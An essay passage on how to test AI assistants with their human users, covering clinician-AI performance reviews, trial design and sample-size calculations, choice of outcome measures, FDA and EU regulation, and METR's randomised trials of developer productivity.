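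But poor performance and slowness do not explain all of the lost benefit. MYCIN chose treatments about as well as specialists did. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 did not slow physicians down, yet they gained little from using it, even though the model alone scored far higher than they did.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier review for generative AI (which produces text or images), using 420 papers, almost all of them new.

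| Difference in standard deviations | Mostly older AI (2024 review) | Generative AI (2026 review) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative AI had much the same effect as the older systems, which counts against the objection. The second row is less certain for generative AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only a small part of their work. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of them probably tested models weaker than today's.

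To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary only the model, for example by randomly assigning similar clinicians to an older or a newer one with the same screen, instructions and cases. If the newer model scored 15 points higher alone and its users scored nearly 15 points higher too, the old record would be a poor guide. If its users gained only 2 points, the later steps would still be the main obstacle.

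The objection is convincing about speed and convenience, but its claim that people will make better use of a stronger model remains untested. Existing studies come close to testing it, but Everett and colleagues kept GPT-4 and changed how physicians worked with it, and the Oxford study compared three models of about the same generation.

### Letting the AI decide alone

The opposite objection is that the human is the problem when the machine does best alone. In the worked example, the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the clinician using it in about 818, so about 82 fewer patients get a correct diagnosis when she is involved. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same kind of loss in tasks where the AI was stronger than the human. In the medical trials that Wang and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. As models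 improve, they will outperform people in more tasks.

The argument is incomplete for diagnosis because the machine's score usually depends on facts that a clinician has already collected. She could give up the final decision and still collect these facts, but removing her entirely would lose them. A chatbot can recover some of them by interviewing the patient, as Google's SymptomAI did, but an interview can't show whether the patient's abdomen is tense.

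Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 5 of them fatal, while the clinician with the tool makes 182 errors, 2 of them fatal. Most patients would prefer the clinician with the tool. It is equally possible that the clinician makes more fatal errors, since a clinician may wrongly overrule a warning that would have saved a life. Studies that report only the percentage of correct answers cannot show which of the two makes fewer fatal errors.

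A machine working alone would also need somebody to notice when it got worse. People could see the Leeds program's decline at one Scottish centre because doctors there were still making their own diagnoses. If doctors come to depend on the tool and lose skill, they become less able to check it or take over when it fails. This weakens both the case for keeping them in the decision and the case for removing them.

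The clinician can also review part of the work rather than all or none of it. In the worked example, at least one of the clinician and the tool is right in 95% of cases, so together they could score up to 5 points higher than the tool alone. Dividing the work is one way to get closer to that 95%. In MASAI, the AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, but radiologists still decided which women to recall. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The finding came from comparing separate studies, so other differences between those studies might explain it. Only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 review had tested such a division.

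To justify removing the clinician, researchers would need a trial with three groups: clinicians alone, clinicians with the AI, and the AI alone. The trial would have to enroll ordinary patients rather than selected cases, and the AI would have to collect its own facts. The trial would also need to be large enough to detect serious harm and count it separately from minor mistakes.

Screening is a much easier test for AI than diagnosing a patient with vague abdominal pain, because the AI gets the same image as the radiologist and nobody has to take a history. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone at the initial reading found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

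## How to test a language model assistant with its users

People testing a language model assistant should first write down the benefit they expect, because the right users, tasks, comparator and outcome all depend on that benefit.

### Start with the claimed benefit

An assistant might make diagnoses more accurate, save time, cut costs, give more people access to care or improve patients' health. Success on one of these implies little about the others. In Kenya, AI Consult improved the ratings of clinical officers' notes but did not save the officers time. Agweyu and colleagues found that the median visit lasted 11 minutes both with and without the tool, and visits with it were if anything slightly longer.

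| Claimed benefit | Users and tasks | Comparator | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clinicians who will use the tool, with their ordinary patients | Their usual references and colleagues | Correct diagnoses and treatments, with dangerous errors counted separately |
| Time | The same clinicians on normal shifts | Their usual way of working | Minutes per patient, including time spent checking the advice |
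| Cost | Whole clinics | Usual care | All spending, including extra tests and running the software |
| Access | People who wait too long or get no care | Whatever they do now | How many get suitable care, and how soon |
| Health | Patients with a real risk of a bad outcome | Usual care | Recovery, complications, admissions and deaths |

A study that tests whether an assistant saves time or money should also measure whether care gets worse, since a clinician can save time by thinking less. The MASAI researchers wanted to reduce the number of mammogram readings, so they decided in advance how large an increase in interval cancers would be unacceptable.

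An assistant that is less accurate than a doctor could still help people who cannot see one, so comparing it with doctors does not show its value to them. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who did not take part in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may have its biggest effect on access to care. The trial could not test this because all of its patients had already reached a clinic.

The choice of patients also limits what a trial can show. Agweyu and colleagues left out people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, which is understandable because someone had to explain the study and get consent before the visit. But the exclusion removed some of the patients for whom good advice could matter most, and probably lowered the number of treatment failures.

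### Comparators and the two-by-two design

The form, training or search tool that comes with an assistant may help even without the model, as the paper form apparently did in the four-group comparison of the Leeds program. The simplest solution is to give the comparison group everything except the model. If clinicians with the assistant get coaching, the others should too, and if the assistant searches medical guidelines, the others should have a good way to search them.

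A *two-by-two design*, the simplest kind of factorial design, goes further and tests the assistant and the coaching together and separately. Here is an example with invented numbers, showing the share of visits with a treatment error in each of four groups of clinicians:

| | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50% | 44% |
| Assistant | 47% | 38% |

The assistant reduces the error rate by 3 percentage points without coaching and 6 points with it, an average of 4.5. Coaching reduces it by 6 points without the assistant and 9 points with it, an average of 7.5, so a clinic with little money should start with coaching. A trial that compared only clinicians who had both with clinicians who had neither would find an error rate 12 points lower, and readers would probably credit the software for the reduction.

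Every clinician contributes to both averages, so the design can test coaching as well as the assistant with few extra participants. But testing whether the two work better together requires a much larger study. In this example, confirming that coaching makes the assistant more effective would take about nine times as many patients as confirming the assistant's average effect.

A hospital that would never introduce the assistant without coaching can leave out the assistant-only group and test three groups instead of four. It still needs the coaching-only group, or it may pay for software when coaching alone would have worked nearly as well.

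### Patients, clinicians or clinics

Randomising individuals works well for a chatbot that members of the public use alone, because one person's conversation rarely affects another's result. Clinicians carry over what they learn from the tool to patients they treat without it, which is why Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers. If the assistant changes how a whole team works, as a sepsis alert does when both a nurse and a doctor must respond, researchers should randomise wards or clinics.

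Even when researchers randomise clinicians, some patients see clinicians from both groups, as 306 did in the Kenyan trial. A mistake in the record system also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Such mixing makes a useful tool look less useful than it is. If one in ten patients in the comparison group in effect received AI-assisted care, the difference between the groups would shrink by a tenth, and the trial would need about 23% more patients to detect it.

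Randomising whole clinics prevents most of this mixing but requires many more patients. Researchers who randomise clinicians can do so separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its 2025 study. One group is then less likely to have far more patients at a clinic where treatment often fails.

### What to record

If researchers record only a trial's final results, nobody can explain why those results were disappointing. Researchers should also log whether the clinician saw the advice, its exact wording, what the clinician then did, and the version of the model and its instructions. They should take particular care to record the version accurately. The report of the Kenyan trial lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, so either the model changed early in the trial or the label is imprecise.

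A small, inexpensive pilot study before the main trial can show how often clinicians use the assistant. If they consult it for only half of their patients, its average effect is roughly halved, and the trial needs four times as many patients to detect it.

To find out how often clinicians follow good and bad advice, researchers also need to know what each clinician would have done without it. They could ask her to enter a plan before she sees the advice, but committing to a plan may itself improve her decisions. Asking for a plan in only a random tenth of visits would limit this effect.

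The assistant can run silently in the comparison group, as the sepsis alert did in the SCREEN trial, so that researchers can compare only the flagged patients in each group. Suppose 35% of visits trigger a red alert, and treatment fails for 4% of those patients and 0.9% of the others, or 2.0% overall. If the assistant helps only the flagged patients and lowers the overall rate to 1.5%, their failure rate must fall from 4% to about 2.6%. Detecting that drop takes about 7,000 visits per group, compared with 10,800 if researchers compare all patients.

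This comparison becomes less reliable if clinicians learn to trigger fewer alerts, as Penda's did, because the flagged patients in the two groups gradually become less alike. So the main analysis should still include every patient.

Reviewers should look for harm in a random sample of all visits, as well as in visits with alerts, because red alerts alone cannot show how often the assistant approved a dangerous plan. An independent safety board should also see the results early. The board for the Kenyan trial reviewed results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

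Reviewers linked none of that trial's 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to AI Consult. This is reassuring, but by a standard rule, a harm that nobody finds in n patients could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, serious harm could affect up to about 1 in 1,600 patients, or 640 people in a million visits.

### How many patients

If researchers randomise individual patients, the number they need in each group is approximately

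n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate without the assistant and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the usual choices of 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% significance level. In Kenya, treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients without AI Consult. Detecting a fall to 1.5% takes

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800 patients per group.

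If the researchers randomise clinicians, they must multiply the required sample size by the standard correction for clusters, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per clinician and r is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89.

| Fall in the failure rate | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, 90 per clinician | Clinicians per group |
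|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 49 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 138,000 | about 1,500 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the first row. They assumed a multiplier of 1.5 and a 10% loss of patients, and aimed for 9,000 patients and 100 officers. They considered extending the trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients.

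Enrolling more patients per clinician helps only up to a point. If outcomes among patients who share a clinician have a correlation of 0.01, 50 clinicians per group can never provide more information than 5,000 individually randomised patients per group, however many patients each clinician sees. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would therefore be impossible with so few clinicians.

Randomizing whole clinics requires even more patients. With 600 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.005, the multiplier is about 4, so each group would need about 43,000 patients from 72 clinics, and Penda has only 16 clinics.

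Researchers can also choose patients who are more likely to have bad outcomes. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in failures takes about 17,300 individually randomised patients per group when the failure rate is 2%, but only about 3,200 when it is 10%. The result might not apply to healthier patients, but it would show whether the assistant can improve health at all.

### When a process measure is enough

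Few organisations can enrol 40,000 patients, so most tests will have to rely on process measures. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear what the main outcome should be for a general-purpose assistant. Measures for a single disease miss most of what such a tool does, and deaths and admissions are rare in primary care. They suggest that better notes and plans may eventually improve patients' health, if good care leads to good outcomes, as is usually assumed.

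A process measure is a good substitute for a patient outcome if earlier trials have shown that the care it measures improves health. Suppose an assistant raises the share of patients who get an effective treatment from 70% to 75%, and the treatment prevents one bad outcome for every 100 people who receive it. A trial needs about 1,250 patients per group to detect the increase in treatment. Bad outcomes would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, say from 2.00% to 1.95%, and detecting that would take about 1.2 million patients per group. In this case it makes sense to measure how many patients get the treatment and rely on the earlier trials for its effect on health.

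The measure also has to describe the care that patients received. Prescriptions filled, tests carried out and referrals attended are much better measures than ratings of the notes, because an assistant can easily make a record look more thorough. In Kenya, ratings of the notes improved while prescribing stayed about the same.

Researchers should also count unnecessary care. An assistant that recommended treatment for everybody would leave no sick patient untreated, but it would expose healthy people to side effects. In the Nigerian study, counting only missed medicines would have shown a small improvement and left out the extra useless tests.

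Counting correct diagnoses is a weaker substitute for measuring patients' health than counting correct treatments, because many correct diagnoses change nothing for the patient. If a test counts only correct diagnoses, the assistant's makers can claim that clinicians diagnose more accurately with it, but they should not advertise that it improves health.

### When models change faster than trials finish

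Developers often object that a model will be obsolete before a large trial of it ends. Agweyu and colleagues published the results of the Kenyan trial almost a year after enrolling the last patient, when models much stronger than GPT-4o were available. They describe the results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

But enrolment took only 12 weeks and follow-up another two. Most of the delay came later. The journal received the paper in December 2025 and took almost six months to accept it. Researchers could avoid much of this delay by releasing their results as soon as they finish the analysis.

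The objection is much stronger for small effects. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling the 41,000 patients needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about a year. Detecting a fall to 1.8% would take more than six years, by which time nobody would still be using the original model.

One response is to test in stages, so that each new version repeats only the stages it needs. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks for views on such an approach. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, lists the five kinds of clinical test in the paper:

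1. running the assistant on past patients' data
2. running it silently during real care
3. having it deal with actors trained to play patients
4. asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases
5. studying it prospectively with patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The first two stages are easy enough to repeat for every new version, but they measure only standalone accuracy, so developers have to test with real users well before the final stage. Simulated users can help developers find faults earlier, but in the Oxford study they predicted real people's results poorly. A new version needs another user test if it writes longer answers, sounds more confident or raises more alerts, even when its answers are more accurate. A version that changes only a few facts may not need one.

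A *platform trial* can continue as models change. Researchers add new versions of the assistant and drop old ones, but keep one comparison group of clinicians who work without it. They should compare each version with that group's results from the same months, because otherwise a winter flu outbreak could make a new version look worse. A platform trial needs permanent staff and funding, and some clinicians must work without the assistant for years.

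Repeated short trials are easier for a single network to organise. Four trials the size of the Kenyan one, each using the best version available at the time, would enrol nearly 39,000 patients in total. Their combined result would estimate the effect of having an up-to-date assistant, which is probably what a health service wants to know. However, each trial would be too small to show whether one version was slightly better than the last, and a good average could hide one harmful version.

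The fourth approach is to release the assistant sooner and monitor it closely. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this approach because a study before release covers only one version of the assistant and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics and its clients would also benefit commercially, but it is right that some failures appear only in wide use, and that another company may change the model behind an assistant without involving the assistant's maker.

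The monitoring methods in the paper are repeated benchmark tests, reviews of samples of the assistant's work and checks for drift. These could reveal that a model has become worse, but not that patients do better with it, because they have no comparison group. US clinics used mammography software for years before large studies found no clear benefit, and closely monitoring the software's marks would not have revealed this.

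Monitoring would be much more informative if the release were randomised. A health service could switch the assistant on in different clinics in random order, or leave a random tenth of clinicians without it for a while. With only a tenth in the comparison group, the study would need about 2.8 times as many patients as one with equal groups, but most of them would get the assistant anyway. A sensible programme would also run silent tests of every version and a small user test whenever the advice changes noticeably.

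### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a study. DECIDE-AI is one for the first small studies of an AI tool in real care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and 151 experts helped develop it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI. For one of them, researchers describe the intended users, how the tool will fit into their work and what effect it should have on patients, which is almost the same as stating the claimed benefit first.

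Two other guidelines cover larger trials, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the final report. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review of cancer treatment, notes that under CONSORT-AI, reports should describe how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what errors occurred. Researchers often overlook CONSORT-AI. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* cites an evaluation in which only 10 of 65 randomised AI trials mentioned it.

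CONSORT-AI also fits language models poorly. Its checklist includes the algorithm's version, but an assistant's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and any documents it can search. A 2026 review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, proposes an extension that would require a full description of all three and list the kinds of error typical of generative AI.

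Newer guidelines already include most of the missing items. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical studies of these models in general. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers tests of chatbots that give health advice. Neither is specifically for randomised trials, and following a checklist can't fix a poor design. For example, a trial could report everything correctly and still compare the assistant with clinicians who had no references.

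### What regulators ask for in 2026

Many assistants for clinicians do not need FDA clearance. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains that software is not a medical device under US law if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must offer recommendations to a health professional, and it must let her review the reasons for them so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

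An assistant that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms could meet all four criteria. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Software for urgent decisions also counts as a device, because a clinician under time pressure cannot properly check the reasons for its suggestions and is more prone to automation bias.

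The fourth condition is hard to judge for language models, because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any recommendation. Physicians did worse when researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's answers, even though they had taken a course on checking such answers. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether their software meets this condition. These tests involve real users but don't have to show that the users make better decisions.

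The August discussion paper applies to assistants that do count as devices. Under its proposals, a tool would need more evidence the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong answer could cause. Developers would also test the finished product as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Such testing is a clear improvement on exam questions, but the paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals, says the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

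In the European Union, a medical assistant may fall under both medical device law and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under changes adopted in 2026, the Act's rules on high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The changes also let the EU limit the Act where medical device law already has similar requirements. The European Commission had gone further in December 2025, proposing to remove medical devices from most of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

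Medical device law already applies. The MDCG, a group representing the member states, notes in its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) that the manufacturer must "specify and justify" how much clinical evidence its product needs, so the amount can vary widely. European regulators cleared Prof. Valmed, for example, which had no clear effect on physicians' accuracy in its randomised trial.

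Regulators do not review every assistant as a medical device. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so the trial went ahead with approval from ethics committees and other authorities but no device review. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a regulator has checked whether an assistant helps its users, and may have to run a test itself or demand one from the seller.

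### A test with software developers

Programming is a useful comparison because developers also work with assistants that can do much of the job alone. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The tasks were not simple exercises. One participant, Domenic, worked on software that reproduces most of a web browser.

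Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%. The health workers in Nigeria also had a higher opinion of their assistant than the physicians who checked their plans did. In both fields, relying on a survey of users would have led to the wrong conclusion.

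The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). AI may have made no difference in either group, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers who expected the most from AI often stayed out of the study.

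Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that the experiment could no longer measure the effect reliably.

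Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on people's own sense of their speed, which can be wrong. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered the gap between felt and measured speed.

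The developer studies support testing assistants with their users, but they also strengthen the objection that models keep changing. Within about a year, the estimate for the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable gain. Better tools may explain much of this change, though practice and the choice of tasks could have contributed.

Medical researchers may soon have the same trouble finding people willing to work without AI. A clinic can at least include every eligible patient who arrives, whereas METR's developers chose which tasks to submit. But clinicians can refuse to take part. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers had to exclude 570 patients because the officers who saw them had not consented.

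METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks they dislike, but they have the same weakness as vignettes in medicine. Randomising developers might make even more of them refuse to join, because some would have to do all their work without AI. The best time for a randomised trial is therefore when an assistant first arrives, before its users depend on it.
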